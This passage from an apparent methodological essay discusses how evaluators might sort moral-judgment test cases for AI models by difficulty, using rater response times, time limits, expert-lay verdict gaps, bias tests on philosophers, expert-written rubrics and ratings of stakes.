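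*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds a training method on the same model. When a is 1, dividing the average choice (coded +1 or −1) by the average time gives v exactly. In a test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of roughly 500,000 images generated from text, the method estimated preferences more accurately than training on choices alone. Nobody had timed the people who compared the images. The researchers simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

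*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that an AI system that sees only the choices of a new kind of rater cannot always adapt to that rater's preferences, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof also assumes the drift-diffusion model.

Some evidence comes from real choices. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree. Choices alone do not reveal it, because a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. The researchers reanalysed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples of the data.

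With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. The estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Using response times therefore reduced the error only slightly, from 6 or 7 degrees to about 4. Choosing between sums of money is also much simpler than judging a long answer to a moral question.

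Results on text are worse. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models to treat a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences. They compared times only within the same rater, since some people are generally faster than others. With simulated times, their method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a standard model trained on choices. They also tried MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per comparison. The recorded times did not help. Ranking the comparisons by how much the four raters agreed raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

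Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times did not help because MultiPref's raters also had to record how strong their preference was and justify it, so the times included more than making the choice. That may be right, but few other datasets could be used to test it, because standard preference datasets do not yet include response times, as Echenique and colleagues note. For now, an evaluator who already has several verdicts on each case has little reason to expect response times to improve the sorting.

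### Comparing verdicts with and without a time limit

An evaluator can set how much time people get instead of recording how long they take. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this in *QuALITY* to build a reading test for AI models. They hired 22 writers to write four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. Five people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text first and answered without a time limit, taking about 50 to 60 minutes for a set of 20 questions.

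A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong while the readers with time got it right. Of the 6,737 questions in the dataset, 3,360 were hard. When new readers without a time limit tried a sample, their majority answer was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the others. The design therefore measured checkability at two time budgets and picked out questions that people can usually answer, but not in 45 seconds.

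Some questions may have been hard to answer in 45 seconds because the relevant paragraph was difficult to find, not because they required deeper understanding. Readers said that 26.1% of hard questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of easy ones.

Guessing would cause more trouble with value judgments. If five people guess among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time, so guessing makes few hard questions look easy. With only two verdicts, the majority of any odd number of guessers will be right half the time. An evaluator who copied the design for "acceptable or unacceptable" would therefore class as easy about half the cases on which hurried raters had to guess. A better test would compare the share of raters who reach the reference verdict under the time limit with the share who reach it without one, using enough raters to measure the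 difference.

The design also depends on an answer key. In QuALITY, the key was the majority answer among the question's writer and the readers with time. Pang and colleagues discarded 883 of 7,620 questions because no answer had a majority or because most readers found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. An evaluator could make a key for value cases in the same way and call it considered judgment. But a similar rule for discarding questions would remove many contested dilemmas, leaving mainly cases like the contract, on which people agree once they have read carefully. Those cases are worth testing, but they would not represent all the value judgments that people find hard.

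A rater's own later verdict could replace the answer key. In a second experiment, Cummins and Cummins asked 65 students for a verdict within six seconds, then let them answer again with no time limit. With more time, students became more willing to accept harm for the greater good, but only in the dilemmas that had earlier divided people and taken longest to judge. One of these was "Crying Baby", where 40% of the students in the first experiment had approved. A time limit would therefore flag much the same cases as disagreement does.

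The shift does not show that the second verdicts were better, because reflection may lead raters to correct a hasty answer or to make excuses for a bad one. Asking raters what changed their minds would at least identify those who had corrected a mistake, such as missing a clause.

Larger studies found that a few more seconds had little or no effect on moral judgments. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people under time pressure favoured the greater good in 48.6% of their verdicts on moral dilemmas, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait before answering. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the shift Cummins and Cummins observed. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) also found no significant difference in moral judgments between hurried and delayed groups, in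 a sample of about 1,500 people. On its shorter questions, the hurried group averaged 7.1 seconds and the delayed group 17.3.

Opposite shifts on different cases could cancel out in these averages, so an evaluator would need the results for each case. The delays were also too short to test the effect of investigating a case. Ten extra seconds might be enough to reconsider a first impression, but not to read a contract or ask an expert.

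To find the point beyond which more time stops helping, an evaluator has to try time limits long enough for a proper investigation. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a pilot in which people judged answers to reading questions within 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Raising the limit from 60 to 90 seconds made them only very slightly more accurate. But *QuALITY* shows that people can do much better on hard reading questions when they have time to read the whole text, so the small gain does not mean that accuracy had levelled off.

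### Reading, practice, giving up and caution

Differences in text length can easily hide differences in the time needed to reach a judgment. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds longer to read a 500-word case than a 200-word one. Response times for the slowest and fastest dilemmas in Cummins and Cummins' first experiment differed by less than five seconds. The drift-diffusion model accounts for reading by adding a "non-decision time" to the decision time. Researchers often treat this as a constant, but Sawarni and colleagues point out that it may vary with the text in language tasks.

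Cummins and Cummins reduced the problem by scrolling each story past students two and a half lines at a time and starting the timer only when the question appeared. But the question averaged about 22 words, and students could have made up their minds before they saw it. An evaluator who uses longer cases should at least compare cases of similar length.

Response times also change as raters judge more cases. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* (2017) found that people answered moral dilemmas faster in a second session than in the first. Practice can make later cases look easier. Fatigue can make them look harder if raters slow down, or easier if they rush. Giving each rater the cases in a different random order spreads these effects across the cases but does not remove the noise they add.

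Raters who give up are a more serious problem, because they can make the hardest cases look easy. Someone faced with a 40-page contract may skim the first page and approve it within a minute. The drift-diffusion model can represent this with a boundary that falls over time, so that the rater needs less and less evidence to decide. A falling boundary fitted Zhu and colleagues' data less well than a fixed one, but their students had only three seconds per choice and already knew the pictures, so they had little opportunity to lose patience. Pang and colleagues paid their hurried readers a bonus for each correct answer and mixed in questions to catch people who weren't trying. An evaluator of value judgments can also mix in such questions, but can pay for correct answers only where there is a reference verdict.

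High stakes may have the opposite effect, by making raters more cautious. Suppose v is 0.5. With a = 1, raters reach the favoured verdict with probability 0.73, and the mean time is 0.92. If high stakes lead them to double their caution to a = 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the mean time to 3.05. Raters now agree more but take over three times as long, although the evidence is no weaker. Sorting by time would therefore move the case into a harder stratum, while sorting by consensus score would move it into an easier one.

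Comparing times only within the same rater, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, does not fix this, because the same person may be more cautious about a transplant than about a family quarrel. With many verdicts on each case, an evaluator could estimate v and a separately. The split between verdicts gives the product av, and the average choice divided by the average time gives the ratio v/a. In the example, these are 1 and 0.25, so v = 0.5 and a = 2. But the evaluator must know how much of the time raters spent reading, and the calculation assumes that all raters share the same v and a, which they often won't on contested cases.

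## Differences between expert and lay judgments

Extra time helps a rater who only has to find the unfair clause in a contract, but it helps much less when judging a case requires knowledge that takes years to acquire. An evaluator can find such cases by asking experts and lay people the same questions and looking for those on which the two groups differ.

### The GPQA filter

Researchers have already compared expert and lay answers to science questions. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after an adjustment for errors found in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside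 the field could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. These questions are easy for specialists to check and hard for other people, even with plenty of time.

The questions are no longer hard for AI systems. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. But non-specialists find the questions as hard to check as they did in 2023. The filter selects questions that are difficult for people, which is what an evaluator of human oversight needs, but it is a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

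Moral questions usually have no answer key, so the experts' own verdict has to serve as the answer. This makes it much easier for a question to pass the filter by luck. Suppose two experts and three non-experts all guess. If the question has four options and a fixed key, both experts are right and most of the non-experts are wrong about 5% of the time. If it has two possible verdicts and no key, the experts agree half the time, and most of the non-experts take the other side in half of those cases, so 25% of cases pass. An evaluator of value judgments therefore needs far more than two experts per case.

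Moral experts are also harder to identify. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that a tennis player wins or loses and a chemist's experiment succeeds or fails, but moral expertise has no comparable test of performance. An evaluator has to rely on job titles and degrees, and hope that the people who hold them have better judgment.

Finally, the filter counts disagreement with the experts as error. That is reasonable in chemistry, but someone who rejects an ethicist's verdict may understand the case well and care about different things.

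### Measuring the gap

For a case x, let p_E be the share of experts who find the conduct acceptable and p_L the share of lay raters who do. The gap between them is

G(x) = |p_E(x) − p_L(x)|

If 90% of experts and 30% of lay raters find some conduct acceptable, the gap G is 0.6. Quite different cases can have the same gap. G is 0.5 when all the experts and half the lay raters say "acceptable", and also when the shares are 60% and 10%. If the expert majority sets the reference verdict, lay checkability is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, where four in ten experts also disagree with the reference verdict. An evaluator should therefore report both shares as well as the difference.

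Small expert panels add noise to comparisons with lay raters. If ten experts and 100 lay raters all come from the same evenly divided population, the share of each group choosing a given answer will still differ by about 0.13 on average.

The table gives four combinations of agreement within the groups and between them.

| Within each group | Between the groups | Example: experts, lay raters | G | What it suggests |
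|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Same verdict | 95%, 95% | 0 | The case is easy for both groups, or both make the same mistake |
| Agreement | Opposite verdicts | 95%, 10% | 0.85 | Experts know more, have different values or share a bias |
| Division | Similar split | 55%, 50% | 0.05 | The case is contested, and expertise does not settle it |
| Division | Different splits | 70%, 35% | 0.35 | Expertise or background sways some people, but neither group gives a clear verdict |

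GPQA Diamond keeps only questions like those in the row with opposite verdicts. Sorting by the gap G alone would put a case that everyone finds easy next to one that divides experts and the public alike, because G is near 0 in both cases. Telling them apart requires the consensus score within each group.

Many real cases will be mixed. If experts agree and lay raters split evenly, the lay raters may be guessing. Cases where lay raters are sure and experts are divided are harder to resolve, because the experts may have noticed a difficulty that lay raters missed but can't offer a verdict to replace the lay one.

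Large gaps between expert and lay judgments also affect a model's score, because evaluators get their reference verdicts from different groups. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, which came from crowds in some papers and from experts in others. If the expert and lay majorities disagree on 20 cases in 100, a model that always sides with the expert majority will score 100% against the experts' verdicts and 80% against the public's.

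### Testing philosophers for bias

Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates for moral experts, and some philosophers have argued that their trained intuitions are more trustworthy than the public's. Tobia and colleagues (2013) note that this "expertise defence" requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, in the sense that irrelevant factors are less likely to affect them.

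In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here* explains that this second requirement can be tested without an answer key. For example, the order in which someone reads two dilemmas should not change their verdicts. If it does, something other than the merits of the cases has influenced them.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order of cases affects the moral judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair of cases was the footbridge dilemma and the switch case, in which someone saves five people by switching a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one. People were more likely to judge the two actions morally equivalent if they read the footbridge dilemma first. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

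The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Asking experts for their reasons may therefore be an unreliable way to check their verdicts, since the reasons may have shifted along with the verdicts.

A larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley cases, participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. They chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving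 everyone. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. People tend to take the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, though the numbers are identical.

The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this made no difference. Nor did being familiar with the problems, already having a stable opinion, or claiming expertise on the specific issue.

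Later work is slightly more favorable to ethicists. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five biases and found that ethicists were less biased than lay people on two and not significantly different on the other three, according to an extract on the blog Ethical Psychology (2021). Both groups were clearly susceptible to bias overall.

These experiments undermine the idea that philosophers have especially stable intuitions, but they do not show that philosophers are no better at moral judgment, because resisting bias is only one part of it. The trolley and disease cases are a few sentences long and contain all the relevant facts, so they barely test whether someone knows what to ask or notices what is missing. An evaluator who wants to measure G should show both groups the cases in random order and with the same wording, since otherwise some of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

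### Lay people and experts as judges of advice

Another way to test for expertise is to have people compare experts' answers with everyone else's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models and a group of lay people to analyse 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Then 590 people recruited online compared pairs of answers on each of these five skills.

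The models did at least as well as the lay writers on all five. The researchers estimated each writer's strength from who won the comparisons, on a scale where a lead of β gives a winning chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). GPT-4o led the lay writers by 0.33 at identifying relevant features, so it would beat them about 58% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and added answers from academic moral philosophers. This time, three models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 lower, enough to lose to them about 59% of the time. The 586 assessors rated the philosophers' answers no better than the lay answers on any of the five skills. The philosophers' largest reported lead was 0.10, for reaching clear conclusions, enough to win about 52% of the time.

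The researchers had expected the philosophers to do better. The way the researchers chose the answers may explain the result. For each scenario, they entered only the best answer from each group, out of three by philosophers and usually five or six by lay people. The assessors therefore never saw a typical lay answer, and the lay group had more chances to produce a good one.

The assessors also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. On average, 73% of those who compared the same two answers on the same skill picked the same winner. By comparison, if eight people each toss a coin, the more common side will come up about 64% of the time on average. The researchers' own simulation confirmed that agreement was better than chance.

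Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, has since called the set of scenarios too small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he adds that length and style often sway human raters. His group later tested models on 1,000 cases and found that irrelevant material made little difference to which features the models picked out. The models' poor results in the second experiment are therefore out of date, but the later test does not show whether philosophers do better than lay people.

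The deeper problem is that lay people judged the philosophers' answers. If philosophers see something that most people miss, most people may not recognise it in a written answer either. A lay panel could not have confirmed the experts' advantage on GPQA by reading their answers to questions the panel itself got wrong. The null result could therefore mean either that philosophers have no advantage or that they have one lay raters can't detect.

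A comparison of GPT-4o with a professional ethicist has the same problem. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people in the US rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 dilemmas. People rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language, which may explain some of its lead.

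In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to trusting such ratings because someone reading quickly might have legitimate trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o's advice was better, but it does not show that Appiah's was better, because someone can think for a long time and still be wrong.

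Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), researchers at the Wharton School, answered part of the objection by recruiting expert raters. Their paper, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas from the same column. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and one rabbi). None of the raters knew which advice came from the model.

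Raters who scored each piece of advice separately found the two sources about equally useful. When both answers were shown side by side, online raters chose GPT-4's in 59.6% of cases, MBA students in 51.3% and experts in 55.5%. The gap of about four percentage points between experts and online raters is weak evidence that the two groups judge alike, because only 11 experts made these comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' preference runs from about 34% to 75%, so they could have been considerably more or less favourable to the model than lay people were.

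The experts also took longer. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, an earlier working paper on the same study, gives a median of 39 minutes for experts who compared the answers side by side, 29 for online raters and 23 for MBA students. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from time spent as well as expertise.

Asking raters which advice is more useful also differs from asking them what someone should do. If two replies recommend the same action, raters are choosing between explanations. To measure G, the researchers needed to ask each rater for their own verdict on the dilemma, preferably before showing them any advice.

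Lay raters may be easiest to persuade where their own judgment is weakest. *A moral Turing test* found that people preferred AI-written moral justifications more strongly in complex scenarios. They also agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, whether or not a person had. If complex scenarios are harder to check, comparing the public's ratings of experts and AI is least informative in the cases where an evaluator most wants an expert.

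### Philosophers as authors of the marking scheme

Experts can set a standard without giving verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 dilemmas with scoring rubrics, 53 philosophy experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria, according to Scale AI. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and 3, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets it. *Notes on MoReBench* puts the judge's F1 score at about 76%. This score falls when the judge misses criteria that an answer meets or credits criteria that the answer fails. Even strong models got only around 60 to 75% of the available points.

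Zhu and Lazar suspected that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models had written open-ended answers, which aren't expected to mention everything. So they had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. Rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6 to 89.0% of the considerations in the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72% on those dilemmas.

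The models' rubrics included most of what the philosophers considered important. But the capture rate penalizes only omissions, so a rubric that listed every conceivable consideration would score 100%. Four small models, with three to eight billion parameters, had capture rates of 81.2 to 86.2%, and two of them scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the capture rate barely separates these models from the leading ones, it is a poor guide to who understands a dilemma best.

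Zhu and Lazar also looked for considerations that appeared only in the human rubrics or only in the model rubrics. They used 11 models and chose the 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to have most to add. Even on these dilemmas, each model rubric included on average about five criteria missing from the philosophers' rubric and omitted about two of the philosophers' criteria. Nearly half of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were nearly equal, with 917 criteria found only in human rubrics and 878 only in model rubrics. The models' advantage was therefore largely in describing good reasoning, and much less in identifying possible harms.

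Of the human criteria, 44% broke the generality rule, which requires a criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the criteria against this rule and proposed changes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed.

The rise in scores after the rewrite supports the complaint that many criteria were too narrow, but it doesn't prove that the models had reasoned well all along. AI models both found and repaired the faults, and a more general criterion is easier to satisfy whatever the quality of the answer. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The range of scores across all 13 models narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6. The new rubrics may be fairer but less useful for deciding which model to trust.

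Anyone who uses experts as the reference most needs to know how well a second philosopher would score against the first one's rubric, and that number is missing. Lazar similarly complains that there is no human baseline, without which nobody knows what 60 or 70% means. The models' original results would be about as good as an expert's if a second philosopher also scored 70%, but poor if that philosopher scored 95%.

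The same problem affects systems that learn from a single expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's answers to cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could predict what its own trainer would say. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and even which ethical framework to use. An evaluator should therefore have at least two experts work on each case independently, and report how well each expert does when judged by the other's standard before scoring any model.

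### Explaining a gap

Suppose that 90% of experts on research ethics approve of a trial in which half the patients get a placebo, but only 30% of lay raters do. The experts may have more skill or knowledge. For example, they may know that no existing treatment works, so the patients on placebo lose nothing. They may instead have different values, and care more than the public does about benefits to future patients. Or they may share a professional bias, because people who spend their careers around placebo trials may have stopped noticing what is troubling about them.

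An evaluator can test whether skill explains the gap by telling lay raters the fact they were missing and asking again. If approval rises from 30% to 80%, most of the gap probably came from not knowing that fact. The evaluator shouldn't mention what the experts concluded, or some raters may defer to them. Another useful check is to give a different group an equally polished case against the trial. If that moves people just as far in the other direction, the raters are responding to persuasion, and the rise is weak evidence that they had lacked knowledge.

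Different values are a better explanation if the gap persists after both groups have shown that they understand the same facts. The evaluator can then check whether lay raters who put more weight on future patients in other cases also side with the experts in this one. Experts may also have differed from lay people before their training. If students starting a course in research ethics already approve of the trial at nearly the experts' rate, the profession may attract people with certain values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that personality is related to what philosophical experts believe about free will, so expert opinion may depend partly on who becomes an expert.

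Professional bias is the hardest to detect because the experts who share it will agree with one another. One test is to find people with the same knowledge but different interests, such as patients' advocates trained in trial methods. If they side with the public, the experts' agreement deserves less trust. Another test is to vary a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the experts' judgments change.

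Irrelevant details can create a gap by themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe work by Tobia and colleagues on actor–observer bias, the tendency to judge one's own actions differently from someone else's. Philosophers and other people showed the bias to about the same degree, but in opposite directions. For example, 60% of each group might approve of an action described neutrally. If describing it as the reader's own raises approval by ten points in one group and lowers it by ten in the other, G becomes 0.2, although neither group knows more or has different values.

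Where a case belongs depends on why experts and lay people disagree. If they disagree because experts know more, experts can check the case and lay people can't, as in GPQA. If the groups have different values, the case is contested, and calling the lay raters wrong requires an argument that the experts' values are better. If the experts are biased, their verdict should not be the reference. Several explanations may apply to the same case, so it helps to ask about facts separately. For example, the question of whether an effective treatment already exists can be graded against an answer key, so an evaluator can use GPQA's filter on it without assuming that anyone is a moral expert.

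## Ratings of what is at stake

Raters may split evenly both over who should sit where at a wedding and over which of two patients should get a kidney. They may also take equally long over both questions and differ from experts by the same amount. The proxies described so far would then put the two cases in the same group, although a mistake about the kidney is far worse. An evaluator can separate them by asking raters how much is at stake, for example on a scale from 1 to 10.

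That single number has to cover how bad the harm would be for each person, how likely it is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how long it would take to appear. The first three combine into an expected harm:

expected harm = p × n × h

Here p is the probability, n the number of people and h the harm to each. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 1,000 people and the certain death of one person both come to one expected death, but many raters would probably score them differently. The formula also leaves out delay and reversibility. Unless the instructions specify how much these should count, each rater has to decide.

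### Moral intensity

In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones introduced the term "moral intensity" for how strongly a situation calls for a moral response. Morris and McDonald (2013), in *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments*, list his six components:

- magnitude of consequences, the total harm or benefit (injuring 1,000 people counts for more than injuring ten in the same way, as *Putting the Pieces Back Together* explains)
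- social consensus, how far people agree that the act is good or bad
- probability of effect
- temporal immediacy, how soon the consequences follow
- proximity, how closely the person deciding can identify with those affected
- concentration of effect, how far the consequences fall on only a few people

Reversibility is missing, though a list that another researcher, Collins, published in 1989 includes the permanence of a wrong.

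An evaluator who wants to measure stakes shouldn't add up Jones's components, because one of them is social consensus, so disagreement about a case lowers its total. *Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes* gives such totals for 12 medical cases, with each component scored from 1 to 5. All 12 cases score 4 or 5 for consensus, so disagreement barely affects their totals. It would matter more for geoengineering, which might score 5 for magnitude, 1 for consensus, 3 for probability, 2 for immediacy, 3 for proximity and 1 for concentration, or 15 out of 30. Slashing a neighbour's tyres might score 2 for magnitude and 5 for everything else, or 27.

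People also don't always notice the components. Morris and McDonald gave 182 undergraduates three business dilemmas, each in several versions. In one, managers considered tipping solvents down a storm drain, and the harm followed either at once or decades later. The students' ratings of the components often differed from the levels the researchers built into the stories. *Moral Intensity*, a review of 125 empirical papers, found that only magnitude and social consensus were consistently associated with people's ethical decision-making. An overall stakes rating may therefore depend mainly on the size of the harm and how obviously wrong the act seems, and little on when the harm occurs.

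### Stakes and difficulty

A high-stakes case can be easy to check, like the warning about the failing dam, and a trivial case can be hard to check. The table gives an example of each combination of stakes and difficulty.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A pharmacist dilutes cancer drugs to save money | A government considers geoengineering |
| Low stakes | Someone eats a colleague's clearly labelled lunch | Friends split evenly over whether a guest may bring an uninvited partner to dinner |

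If the majority view is used as the reference verdict, the dinner quarrel is hard to check. But sorting by stakes would place it among the easiest cases and the pharmacist case among the hardest.

Delayed or diffuse effects seem harder to observe, which gives some reason to use stakes as a proxy for how hard a judgment is to check. If a policy slightly raises asthma rates across a country over 20 years, few people will connect the illness with the policy, and raters will get no feedback on their earlier verdicts. But stakes also include size, which often makes an effect easier to see, as with an explosion at a chemical plant. It therefore makes more sense to ask about delay and diffuseness separately, and test whether either predicts checkability, than to ask for an overall stakes rating. A moral intensity score is even less suitable, because it goes down when harm is delayed or widely spread.

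The other argument for including stakes is that errors do more harm when stakes are high. That is a reason to give those errors more weight, but it has no bearing on how likely raters are to catch them.

The choice between a proxy and a weight can change which model looks better. For example, an evaluator might test two models on 200 cases and count a high-stakes error five times as much as a low-stakes one.

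| Cases | Number | Cost per error | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, easy | 90 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| High stakes, hard | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Low stakes, hard | 100 | 1 | 50 | 10 |

Model A does no better than chance on the hard cases, but an evaluator who uses stakes as a proxy for difficulty would conclude that it handles them better than Model B. The evaluator's "hard" group would be the 100 high-stakes cases, of which A gets 95% right and B 91%, and A's lead there comes entirely from easy cases. If the evaluator instead uses stakes as a weight, A's weighted errors total 5 × 5 + 50 = 75 and B's total 9 × 5 + 10 = 55, so B ranks higher.

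An evaluator also has to justify the weight. If a high-stakes error counts more than ten times as much as a low-stakes one, A is ahead again, because it makes five high-stakes errors and B makes nine. The evaluator should therefore sort cases by a proxy other than stakes, then apply the weights and report how the ranking changes with them.

### Agreement on severity

Weights are only as reliable as the ratings they are based on. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) labeled conversations with AI systems as high- or low-stakes. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with scores from 4 to 7 as ambiguous. They then scored 20 examples from each of six datasets themselves, with two people judging each one.

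The two people's scores differed by 1.7 points on average. When the researchers reduced the scores to "high" or "low", the pairs agreed on 78% of examples. If each person called half the examples high-stakes, that would be a kappa of about 0.55, which is modest given that the middle of the scale had already been removed. Agreement was lowest, at 58%, on a dataset where many examples require cultural background knowledge. With so few examples, that level of agreement could be due to chance.

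Raters agreed about as well on a set of deliberately borderline prompts in *Paved with True Intents* (2026). They rated harm on a four-point scale, and kappa was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to two classes.

People find it easier to say which of two cases is worse, provided the cases are far enough apart. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a test of five-level safety labels in which people compared pairs of examples. When the labels were at least two levels apart, people judged the higher-labelled example riskier in 80.2% of pairs and the lower-labelled one riskier in 5.8%. For neighbouring levels, the figures were 61.8% and 15.8%. They called the remaining pairs ties. Such labels can be used to sort cases into a few broad groups, but not to make fine distinctions between weights.

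AI models can agree with one another much more closely. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots and other physical agents, two models scored hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Three human judges compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels, and their majority verdict matched the models' order for 93.3% of the pairs. This result is encouraging, but the judges didn't compare hazards within the same level, which are the hardest to rank. The two models may also make the same mistakes.

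Some disagreement comes from the scales themselves. *MME-Safety* (2026) uses a harm scale from 0 to 10, on which 1 to 3 is minor and reversible, 4 to 6 is irreversible but not lethal, and 7 to 10 is lethal or catastrophic. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) defines three levels by how widely the harm spreads and what it would take to recover. Its moderate level includes severe harm to individuals, while its severe level is mostly for serious, lasting harm to groups. A single murder would fall in the top band of the first scale but probably in the middle level of the second.

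Groups of people also use the same scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of AI-generated images. Members of the public had scored the images from 0 to 4 for harm, while trained raters following guidelines had marked them safe or unsafe. The researchers asked whether images that a demographic group scored higher were more likely to be harmful by a reference standard.

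This relationship was weakest for groups of Latinx and East Asian raters when the trained raters were the reference, and for groups of Black raters when the rest of the public was the reference. The same scores can therefore make different groups look unreliable, depending on whose view of severity is used as the reference. Mishra and colleagues point out that no one can observe true severity directly, and they warn against using their method to exclude groups. An evaluator could instead calculate separate weights from each group's ratings and check whether the models' ranking stays the same.

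### What makes a risk serious

Research on risk perception has found a similar divide between experts and the public. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts and three groups of lay people to rate 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year, while lay ratings followed it only moderately. Two of the lay groups rated nuclear power the riskiest. Experts rated it much lower, and they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays higher than the public did.

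Part of the gap came from disagreement about facts. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, whereas an official study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting any that came later. But experts and lay people broadly agreed on characteristics such as how voluntary, familiar and dreaded each hazard was. Lay ratings of risk were closely related to dread and to the chance that a mishap would be fatal, while the experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics in the study.

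The experts were probably better at estimating deaths, but that doesn't make them right to treat deaths as the only thing that matters. Someone can know the figures and still think it worse to impose a danger on people than to let them choose it. An evaluator can ask experts how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, then ask the public how much more weight the harm should get if people dread it or haven't consented to it.

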